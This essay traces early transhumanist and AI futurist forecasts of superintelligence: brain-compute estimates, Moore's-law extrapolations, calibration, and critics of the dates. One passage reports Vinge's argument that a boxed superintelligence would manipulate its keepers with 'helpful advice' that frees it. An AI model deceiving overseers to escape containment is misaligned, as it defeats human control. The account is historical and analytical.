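# Advocacy and accuracy in early transhumanist and AI futurist writing

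## The early advocates and the choice between persuading and being accurate

From the late 1980s to the early 2010s, a small number of writers, many of them in California, told the public that machines would become more intelligent than people, probably within a lifetime, and several gave dates. Most were transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to exceed the present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. Some looked forward to intelligent machines and some feared them. Their arguments led to the first organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and to a long quarrel over whether the advocates had helped their cause or made it look foolish.

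Their vocabulary is still in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such tasks. The usual argument for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The singularity is the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. Alignment concerns are worries that powerful AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, with serious or fatal results.

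### The people and their organisations

Many of the advocates met through the Extropians. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, Max More and a friend, T. O. Morrow, printed fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and the copying of minds into computers. An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The group's politics were libertarian. Hughes writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at that first conference, on how robots would supersede human beings. The group also drew attention from the British press. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on More, the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor to have his body frozen after death.

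Moravec had already argued in a 1988 book that intelligent machines threatened human existence, and that people had very little choice but to build them. Eric Drexler came to the same circle from engineering. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book-length account of molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which tiny machines would build objects atom by atom. Also in 1986, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work towards its safe use.

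Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, gave the singularity its modern meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", networks that do, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who charted the exponential growth of computing power, brought the idea to far more readers. He was mostly a promoter. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imagined reader asks whether humanity is risking its survival for the benefits of AI.

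Robin Hanson worked in AI for Lockheed and NASA before becoming an economist, and was the group's usual sceptic about sudden change. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined the mailing list in the mid-1990s and founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998. According to Bostrom, its aim was a more "academically respectable" transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. In 2005 Bostrom became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

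Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no formal education after high school, joined the list as a teenager. He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", but it now wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem.

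### How far they disagreed

Outsiders tended to treat these people as a single school. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), Horgan admits that he went into a 2008 interview assuming Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. When Horgan finally asked how the two differed, Yudkowsky gave eleven points. They included that nobody can use a graph of computing power to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem, and that it is false to tell people the world is on course for wonderful times by default.

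Vinge and Drexler both expected superhuman machines fairly soon and thought them a threat. Drexler believed that people could control such a machine, either by isolating it or by giving it rules, and safely use what it produced. Vinge disagreed, arguing that an isolated machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to free it. He thought rules would fail too, because any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competition would favour the unsafe ones.

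Hanson invited a group of futurists to respond to Vinge, and the resulting collection, *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), is the best single record of how much they disagreed. The Extropians' founder, More, doubted that superintelligence would transform the world overnight, because it would need money, cooperation and experiments that take time, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson objected on economic grounds that people make the easy improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence may be harder to get. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up, and better design tools had made engineers more capable without speeding up the progress of computer chips. Alexander Chislenko, another regular on the mailing list, compared naively extending trends to calculating with a son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height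 every five years.

The sharpest disagreement in the collection was over what goals a superintelligence would have. Bostrom thought it would keep whatever values its makers gave it. He thought it possible to build one that turned all the matter in the universe into park benches, but found it hard to see why anybody would, and assumed that a superintelligence would have unintended values only if someone made a serious mistake. Yudkowsky, then eighteen or nineteen, held nearly the opposite view. He thought a superintelligence would work out the right goals for itself, and called giving it arbitrary ones "a hideously bad idea". He warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity".

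The man who later became the best-known voice for alignment concerns began by promoting what he came to fear. His views changed over a few years. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, an early notice from the institute that the Foresight Institute posted, already listed "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed for benevolence, among its subjects and announced that the institute was beginning to "evangelize" it. The early advocates were trying to work out what was true about the future and to recruit others in the same years, often in the same documents.

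### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

The best-known statement of that conflict comes from climate science. In October 1989 *Discover* published an interview with Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who spent much of his career explaining global warming to the public. Schneider said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, with all the doubts and caveats. But they also want to prevent a disaster, which requires public support and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said that each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest.

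Many people who quote the passage stop there. It has one more sentence: "I hope that means being both."

The economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth" in the newsletter of the American Physical Society. Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to print. Schneider (1996) then set out the full text of the genuine quotation in the same newsletter. He complained that even this quotation almost always appeared without its last line and the phrase "double ethical bind". He said he had been objecting to soundbite culture, not recommending exaggeration.

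The full passage supports Schneider on the main point, though perhaps not completely. A "balance" between effectiveness and honesty implies giving up some of one to get more of the other, and in the last sentence he hopes this won't be necessary but doesn't show how to avoid it. In his reply, he suggests using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the caveats. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities rest on data and which on judgement, and to keep "what can happen" apart from "what to do".

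The transhumanists were in a harder position than Schneider in one respect. He advised people who distrusted him to consult the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but there was no such body for superintelligence in the 1990s, so doubtful readers could only check one enthusiast's claims against another's.

### Four faults that look alike

When a prediction turns out badly, critics often say that the speaker hyped it. This charge can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

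A speaker can be sincerely overconfident, believing a claim more firmly than the evidence allows. Yudkowsky's 1998 comment seems to be an example. In it he states as fact how alien civilisations generally pass through their singularities, including how long they usually take to write a self-improving AI, though nobody has any observations on the subject. Two years later he helped found an institute to bring about the singularity, which is decent evidence that he meant what he wrote.

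In deliberate exaggeration, by contrast, speakers say more than they believe. To show this, a critic needs evidence of what the speaker privately believed, such as a letter or a later admission. Hanson came close to making the charge against Vinge, who had written of an "opaque wall across the future" beyond which nothing is knowable. Vinge "clearly does not really believe this", Hanson wrote, since Vinge also enjoyed thinking about what lay on the other side. Hanson may have been right, but a novelist can contradict himself or get carried away by an image without intending to mislead, so an inconsistency in a text is weak evidence of motive. Overclaiming, whether sincere or deliberate, means stating a conclusion more strongly or precisely than the evidence supports.

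A claim can also be so vague that no outcome would count against it. The word "singularity" can make a claim this vague. In his contribution to the 1998 comments, Bostrom found three separate ideas under the word: extremely rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. He could not tell from Vinge's text whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity. Yudkowsky eventually gave up the term, telling Horgan that it had become a "suitcase word" packed with incompatible meanings.

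Finally, a careful claim can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. In the abstract of his paper, Vinge says that "within thirty years" people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He is more guarded in the body, where he says he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also concedes that "maybe it won't happen at all" and gives reasons, one being that the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than the computers of 1992. Bostrom quotes only the abstract in his history. He also cuts short Good's famous line about the first ultraintelligent machine being the last invention that people need ever make, omitting the condition "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. That condition briefly states the alignment problem, and Bostrom left it out even though he cared about the problem a good deal.

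When a claim loses its qualifications, the people who repeat it are not always the only ones to blame. Vinge wrote the abstract himself. Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", and he explained in the 1998 comments that this was "not a prediction; that's a target date", but the shirts did not include that explanation.

### Calibration

To judge whether forecasters are overconfident, we need to know both how often they are wrong and how sure they said they were. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. When forecasters are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence come true.

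Suppose that Ann and Ben each make twenty predictions, and that twelve of each person's come true. Ann gave every prediction a 60% chance. Twelve out of twenty is 60%, so Ann is well calibrated. Ben gave every prediction a 90% chance and should have got about eighteen right. Ben is badly overconfident, although the two have identical records of hits and misses. (Luck is a poor excuse for Ben. If the predictions were independent and each really had a 90% chance, a score of twelve or fewer would turn up less than once in two thousand tries.)

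The method needs many predictions, but the claim that mattered most to the early advocates concerned one event, and a single miss proves little. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a person who says "more probable than not" and means 55% should be wrong in nearly half of such cases. Vinge's phrase, "I'll be surprised", is even harder to score because it could mean a chance of one in five or one in a hundred.

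Being unsure when AI will arrive means allowing for a broad range of dates, not assuming a distant one. As Yudkowsky told Horgan, "Ignorance implies a wide credibility interval", and someone who is certain that AI is distant is also claiming knowledge.

### The median and the most likely year

A wide range of dates creates a further trap, because there is more than one honest way to reduce it to a single year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single year with the highest probability. The two can lie far apart. Here is an invented forecast for AGI, made at the end of 2000:

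| Period | Chance in each year | Chance in the whole period | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2011–2014 | 2.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2015 | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| 2016–2020 | 3% | 15% | 40% |
| 2021–2040 | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| After 2040, or never | – | 40% | 100% |

The mode is 2015, since every other year has less than a 5% chance. The cumulative probability does not reach 50% until the end of 2030, which puts the median fifteen years after the mode. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because the event cannot happen before the date of the forecast, but there is no limit to how late it can be. The long tail of possible delays makes the median later without moving the mode.

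If asked for the most likely year, this forecaster can truthfully answer "2015" while believing there is a 75% chance that AGI will not exist by the end of that year. Most listeners would hear a prediction that AGI will exist by 2015. Anyone who infers a forecast from the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, risks the same mistake.

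## What the early advocates predicted and how they reached their dates

Most of the advocates' dates came from the same calculation. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, then extended the trend in computer power to find the year when a machine could do as much. These dates mostly fell between 2005 and 2030. Some writers presented the result as nearly certain, while others hedged it heavily. A few dates that people later quoted as forecasts were actually deadlines.

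### Good and Moravec

Good's forecast predates the calculation. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in 1965, the same year that Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that chipmakers were doubling the density of their circuits every year. Good opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century, but named no particular year. The underlying worry was older. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to something Good wrote in 1959, and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting machines to take control "at some stage".

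In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match it by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030, and he believed that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. The gap between the two hardware dates reflects a ten-thousandfold fall in price, which takes roughly twenty years if the price of computing halves every eighteen months. A reader could therefore take either 2010 or 2030 as the book's date for computers matching the brain.

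Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, where most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw computing power.

### Estimating the brain

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power in two ways. The first was to count its parts. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons (a hundred billion), and each has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal each other. A synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and Bostrom allowed five bits of information for each signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

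He thought the true figure could not be much higher than this and might be far lower, because the brain seems very wasteful. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

The second way, which Moravec had used in 1997, starts from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already know how to do. Both the retina and robot vision programs detect edges in images. Moravec worked out how much computing a machine needs for this, divided by the number of neurons the retina uses for it, and scaled up to the whole brain. He got 10¹⁴ operations a second, which was ten times his 1988 figure but a thousandth of the estimate from counting synapses. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the retina was more wasteful than the rest of the brain, so he treated 10¹⁴ as a reasonable lower limit.

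A disagreement of a thousandfold looks fatal to any forecast, but the next step makes it almost harmless.

### From computing power to a year

If computer power doubles at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches the brain's level is

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's power ÷ today's power)

The logarithm counts how many doublings are needed. Suppose that the best computer in 2000 does 10¹² operations a second and that the brain does 10¹⁵. The computer must become a thousand times faster, which takes ten doublings. At eighteen months each, that is fifteen years, so the predicted date is 2015. If the brain really does 10¹⁷, the computer needs between six and seven more doublings, so a hundredfold error in the estimate delays the date by only ten years, to 2025.

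| Error in the brain estimate | Delay if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |
| 10 billion times | 33.2 years | 49.8 years | 66.4 years |

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate of the brain's computing power in 2004 if their speed doubled every twelve months, and in 2008 if it doubled every eighteen. For the higher estimate, the same doubling times gave 2015 and 2024. The formula alone gives dates up to two years earlier, so he seems to have rounded up. He then allowed up to ten more years for such machines to become available to AI researchers and not just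 weapons laboratories.

Yudkowsky gave the shortest version of the argument in November 1996, when he was seventeen. He included a six-line "Quick Intro To The Singularity" in a message, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and current computers at 10¹², doubling every eighteen months. At that rate, computers would match the brain in late 2021, after closing a 100,000-fold gap in about 16.6 doublings.

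He then added a step that Bostrom's hardware calculation lacked. Once AIs as good as human researchers are designing the chips, each doubling of computing power takes eighteen months of the AIs' own time. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine calendar months, and the one after that four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to thirty-six months, at which point computing power is infinite. Late 2021 plus three years is about 2025, the date he gave for the singularity.

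He told his correspondent, "Human history ends in less than thirty years", but a few lines later he called the arguments "actually totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because real growth runs into limits. A dish of bacteria, for example, does not outweigh the world after four days. He also thought they were too pessimistic, because bacteria cannot think.

The argument came from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He had announced it to the Extropians ten days earlier, together with its "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. He kept revising the essay, and Laurel Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the opening of a later version onto a blog. In that version, computing speed doubles every two years and "the numbers match in: 2021", which is apparently when computers equal the brain,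 not when the singularity arrives. This reminded Papworth of a joke that, on current trends, Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

Hanson had already challenged the argument in 1998. Yudkowsky (1998), in *The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of explosive growth, "not a technical argument". He agreed that nobody could justify extending an eighteen-month doubling time forever, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities as people. He made this large concession on a mailing list, but the essay's later readers saw the calculation and the year without it.

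### How robust the date really was

Errors in the brain estimate change the dates little, but errors in the doubling time change them much more. Closing a 100,000-fold gap takes about seventeen years if computing power doubles every twelve months and thirty-three if it doubles every twenty-four, and if the doubling stops, the gap may never close.

People raised this at the time. On the day Yudkowsky announced his essay, Eugene Leitl (1996), a fellow member of the Extropians' list, answered his claim about steady doubling with "Not true. We're in the saturation zone already". Leitl complained that memory speeds were hardly rising, so processors increasingly had to wait for data, and that progress came in jumps. Bostrom also doubted that the trend had much predictive power beyond about 2012, after which one would have to ask what was physically possible and accept a wider range of dates. His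 dates of 2015 and 2024 for the higher brain estimate lie beyond that limit, so by his own account they were weak.

Vinge's more radical doubt was that the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. It came from a minority at that year's workshop, who thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed. The formula assumes that the doubling never stops, so it gives a date for any error, however large, and turns this one into a delay of fifty years. Vinge instead thought that if the minority was right, engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, the curves would level off in the early 2000s, and there might never be a singularity.

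### The step that nobody could calculate

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs software to be intelligent, so the date of human-level AI is the date the hardware arrives plus however much longer the software takes. The advocates had decades of good data on hardware but no comparable trend for software. If the software could take anywhere from zero to fifty years longer, the forecast is uncertain by fifty years, however accurately they could predict the hardware.

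They were aware of this. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", and thought that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He gave no figure for the delay, but Bostrom made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists might need "something like fifteen years" to learn the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to copy them. Bostrom admitted that this might underestimate the difficulties, and pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years before.

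The lower brain estimate, Moravec's 10¹⁴, also depends on software, because it assumes that a program can imitate blocks of a thousand neurons efficiently without simulating each cell. Bostrom noted that people might learn how to do this only after they had built a whole artificial brain, too late to help build the first one.

The best argument that software would follow hardware was Moravec's explanation of why AI had disappointed people for so long. For decades, he wrote, AI researchers had worked with about a million instructions a second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Computing got cheaper, but their funding shrank just as fast, so they went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. When the power of their machines finally began to rise in the 1990s, computers started to read text, recognise speech and drive cars. On this account,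 the programmers had never been the main obstacle. Bostrom accepted this explanation and concluded that the field's past failure was little evidence about its future.

The argument deserves some weight, because huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to more recent progress in AI, as Ben Garfinkel observes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). But the fact that AI needs powerful hardware does not imply that it will arrive when the hardware does. Insect-level hardware would have held the field back whether the remaining problems needed five years of work or a hundred.

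Yudkowsky thought he could solve the software problem himself. In the 1998 message he wrote that, given a computer as powerful as the brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years. With much less computing power it might take ten. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He believed it would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it", though he added that others might be able to do it as well. Nobody else could check such a claim, and it was unrelated to the trend in chips. He later wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law".

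Bostrom's hardware forecast came true within the predicted window of 2004 to 2008. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, well past Moravec's figure for the brain. In a postscript that month, Bostrom noted the milestone but added that "no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence" seemed to have occurred. He had never claimed that AI would arrive as soon as the hardware did, and few AI researchers had access to machines of that size.

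### How firmly they stated their dates

Bostrom's article is the most carefully qualified of the group, but it still misled people. In the abstract, he said he would outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, which many readers would take as a forecast. In a postscript of March 2008, ten years after the article was published, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also outline a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, which is the clearest statement of odds in any of these texts.

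The two forecasts in Vinge's paper end in different years, 2023 in the abstract and 2030 in the body. He gave specific years in the body because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, and a fixed range at least doesn't move forward as time passes. Vinge then says in an aside that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which would mean 2013.

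The text also circulated in more than one form. *Technological Singularity*, a version on Moravec's university website, has no abstract, so its readers did not see the phrase "within thirty years". But it also lacks the words "I argue in this paper that", so it plainly asserts that humanity is on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life.

Kurzweil (2001) hedged least, writing that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence "within a few decades" and that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Unlike Moravec, he argued that the growth rate was itself increasing, so doubling times kept shrinking, and extended the curve from computers to technology in general, calling this pattern the "law of accelerating returns". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, notes that he treats the law as proof that the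 singularity is inevitable.

Kurzweil's two famous dates refer to different events. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person, by 2029. He places the singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The later date depends on the threshold he chose, and one a thousand times lower would have given a considerably earlier year from the same curve. Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, reports the date as "2045, or somewhere around then". Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, considered such a future less likely than its enthusiasts supposed, though he did not call it impossible, and he saw it as no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease. Unlike Bostrom, who gave a probability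 for 2033, Kurzweil has attached none to either of his dates. He repeated both in a 2024 book.

### Nanotechnology as a reason for haste

In the version of *Staring into the Singularity* that gives 2021, Yudkowsky adds, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." This was partly because he thought molecular nanotechnology would probably kill everyone if superintelligence did not come first.

Yudkowsky feared "grey goo", an accident in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything around them, but he thought war with such machines far more likely and far more deadly. In the 1999 version of the essay, which Garfinkel quotes at length as an example of overconfidence, he called the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a "virtual certainty". He believed the technology was close because laboratories could already make any DNA sequence they wanted and turn it into protein, and researchers had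 recently used fine probes to form bonds between individual atoms. He recalled an older graph of the smallest objects that people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035, but he thought these advances had put progress ahead of that schedule. He believed Drexler was now suggesting about 2013, and wrote that "my own guess would be no later than 2010".

A few months later, in a long strategy document called *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) put a 95% chance on nanotechnology arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 65% chance on 2007 to 2015, with even odds by 2012. Recent breakthroughs and investments then led him to move the even-odds date to "2010, or earlier", which still left up to half the probability for the years after 2010. The essay had given readers a last possible date, whereas the plan gave them something closer to a median. Both texts call the estimate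 a guess, but only the plan shows how uncertain he was.

Yudkowsky thought deterrence had prevented nuclear war because of particular features of nuclear weapons that nanotechnological weapons would lack. He also thought a ban on the technology would fail, since in any large group at least one party would go ahead. A civilisation in this position would keep changing until it either destroyed itself or created a mind wise and powerful enough to prevent the destruction. He therefore argued for haste, so that this mind would be created before the weapons arrived.

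He then compared the possible routes by estimating when each technology would arrive if work continued at the current rate and none of the others came first. His estimates were 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. He thought uploading was too far behind to arrive first. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, but he considered it easy to invest in and speed up. He therefore set a target of 2010 for finishing an AI, "with 2005 being preferable", and wrote that this was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies.

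Yudkowsky put 2005 and 2010 on his T-shirts because he thought it would be dangerous to finish later. If he had relied only on the computing trend, he would have named a year in the 2020s. But readers could easily mistake his deadline for a forecast. When he announced the plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000, he wrote only that "assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010".

The argument depends mostly on two of its assumptions. The first is that nanotechnology was near as well as deadly. If it was fifty years away, there was no race and no reason to hurry. The second is that a superintelligence would be on humanity's side, a position he then expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to reach by itself. Without that assumption, rushing to build one adds a second danger to that of nanotechnology. Because the argument made delay look fatal, it also discouraged people from examining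 this assumption. He wrote of the kind of singularity they would get, "I don't think we can afford to be picky".

Bostrom reached the same conclusion more calmly in a 2002 paper on risks of human extinction. He argued that a superintelligence could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. If both were coming anyway, it was better for superintelligence to come first. Bostrom's version of the argument can hold even if the dates are quite uncertain, but it still depends on the superintelligence being helpful.

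Yudkowsky gave up the second assumption and no longer wanted to hurry. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he describes his younger self as an "accelerationist" who spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible before he recognised "that AI alignment didn't come free".

### Flare and the plan for an institute

*The Plan to Singularity* also proposed an organisation, and the Singularity Institute was founded about seven months after its release. The goal was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, using each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky had sketched such a program in 1998 and worked backwards from it to the tools he would need. He recorded the moment, before dawn on 28 April 1999, when he thought he could see the full path.

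The path began with Flare, a programming language whose programs, data and running state would all use XML, a general format for labelling information. This would let people and other programs attach notes to any part of a Flare program without breaking it. Yudkowsky thought that people reason in a similar way, by noting arbitrary facts about things, and that a program that could annotate itself would be easier for an AI to understand and rewrite.

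Alongside Flare he planned a series of AI systems called Aicore. A programmer would write a module for a subject such as cash-flow analysis, and Aicore would supply the general reasoning. The first commercial use would be deliberately mundane, helping programmers write and debug software. He reckoned that information technology took half of US capital spending, so even modest savings would create an industry around the system. Volunteers would improve it as they had Linux, and companies would pay for better versions. These improvements would lead first to a compiler that could optimise itself and then to the seed AI, which the team would run on rented supercomputers.

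As evidence that this might work, Yudkowsky relied on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in fields from war games to chip design. He considered it the only real attempt anyone had made to build an artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting" because it meant the field had no long history of failure to explain away. One could just as naturally conclude that a single program, whose code he did not have, is very little evidence for a ten-year timetable.

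He estimated that about $100,000 would get the work started and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, with one programmer on Flare and himself on Aicore. Later the institute might employ a couple of dozen people. He doubted that a group this size could meet the deadline, but thought that with unlimited time it could "probably get all the way to the Singularity". He also made fallback plans in case nanotechnology came first, including self-sufficient space stations that could preserve part of humanity.

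He admitted that little of this existed. Flare had no finished design or publishable description, only half a megabyte of notes, and he confessed to "the sin of aggravated vaporware", meaning he was promoting software nobody had written. By contrast, the project's 2001 documentation, which Garfinkel quotes, claims that "Flare is really good", that it has concepts "never seen before", and that it will solve problems no other language realistically can. Garfinkel, who had not evaluated the language in detail, judged that the institute's technical work from these years was of little clear use to AI.

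By then the strategy had changed. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that much of it had become obsolete since the institute was founded in July 2000. He said that starting an industry might be unnecessary. The institute no longer intended to develop its AI in the open, and a private team would instead build the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the changes to a better understanding of the problem, which might allow the institute to succeed with fewer resources.

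The date also changed from a target to a forecast. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had called 2010 a target and not the most likely date. By 2001 the institute expected its final-stage AI to exceed human intelligence "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It described this fairly wide range as a guess that depended heavily on funding, but the years it thought most likely now nearly matched his earlier target. He might have had good technical reasons for the change, but they had not yet led to a working system. As late as 2005, he wrote in a notice for would-be programmers that the institute's newest theory might let it manage with fewer people, though "those few people will have to be brilliant".

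## The case that overconfident claims damaged the cause

Since at least 2000, critics have told the advocates that they were claiming more than they knew. To show that this damaged the cause, a critic has to establish both that the claims went beyond the evidence and that they made people take the subject less seriously. The first point doesn't prove the second, since people may be won over by a baseless prediction or find a well-supported one absurd. Most of the critics argued hard for the first point and took the second for granted.

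### Objections to the reasoning

In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, objected to a way of thinking he saw throughout the industry, which he called "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents believed that patterns of information were the best way to understand reality, and that people were nothing more than such patterns. His practical objection was that hardware kept getting faster but software was not getting qualitatively better. He expected bad software to keep near-immortality expensive even if everything else became cheap. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and accepted at least one of Lanier's six objections, the one against the belief that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.

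Lanier found the weak point in the computing forecasts, but the poor software of 2000 showed that the date was uncertain, not that it was far away.

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an issue on the singularity. It included *Singular Simplicity*, in which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less progress, despite computers and the contraceptive pill. He attributed the sharp rise in productivity after about 1750 to the spread of capitalism.

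Nordmann argued more convincingly that the success of Moore's law is little reason to expect the same elsewhere, since the trend had lasted partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep up with it. His example was enthusiasts' prediction that direct links between brains and computers would be as fast as speech by 2020. They based this on a rise from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006.

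Two data points fit almost any forecast. If the rate had kept rising by the same amount each year, it would have reached about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some twenty letters. If it had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have passed a million bits a minute. Nordmann himself complained that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit. To remove the need for such concentration, scientists would have to learn how particular thoughts correspond to brain activity, which a trend in bit rates cannot show.

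A commenter on the article, TomC, correctly replied that a history of acceleration was "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition" for a singularity. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns requires progress to speed up across technology in general, but Good's intelligence explosion requires only one machine that can design a better one. Nordmann's criticism therefore applies to Kurzweil but mostly not to Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

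In the same issue, Horgan's *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008) questioned estimates of the brain's computing power. The estimate he attacked multiplies a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second to get 10¹⁶ operations a second, and assumes that those signals are all the computing the brain does. Nobody knows the "neural code", the rules by which the firing of neurons becomes perceptions and memories. In an updated version of the essay, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, Horgan illustrates the problem with two sequences of firing, 010101 and 100011. Each contains three spikes, so they mean the same thing if only the rate matters. If the timing matters too, they can mean different things, and the neuron carries more information. The neurobiologist Steven Rose suspected that hormones and genes process information as well, so that the brain's real power might be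 many orders of magnitude higher.

This objection is weaker than it sounds against the hardware dates, because even a thousandfold error moves them by only about fifteen years. It is much stronger against uploading, since nobody can copy a mind without knowing what to copy. But an AI need not work like a brain. Horgan also reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had admitted that computers could not tell cats from dogs unless somebody painstakingly programmed them to. Within a few years, neural networks had learned to do it from labelled photographs, even though researchers still did not understand the neural code.

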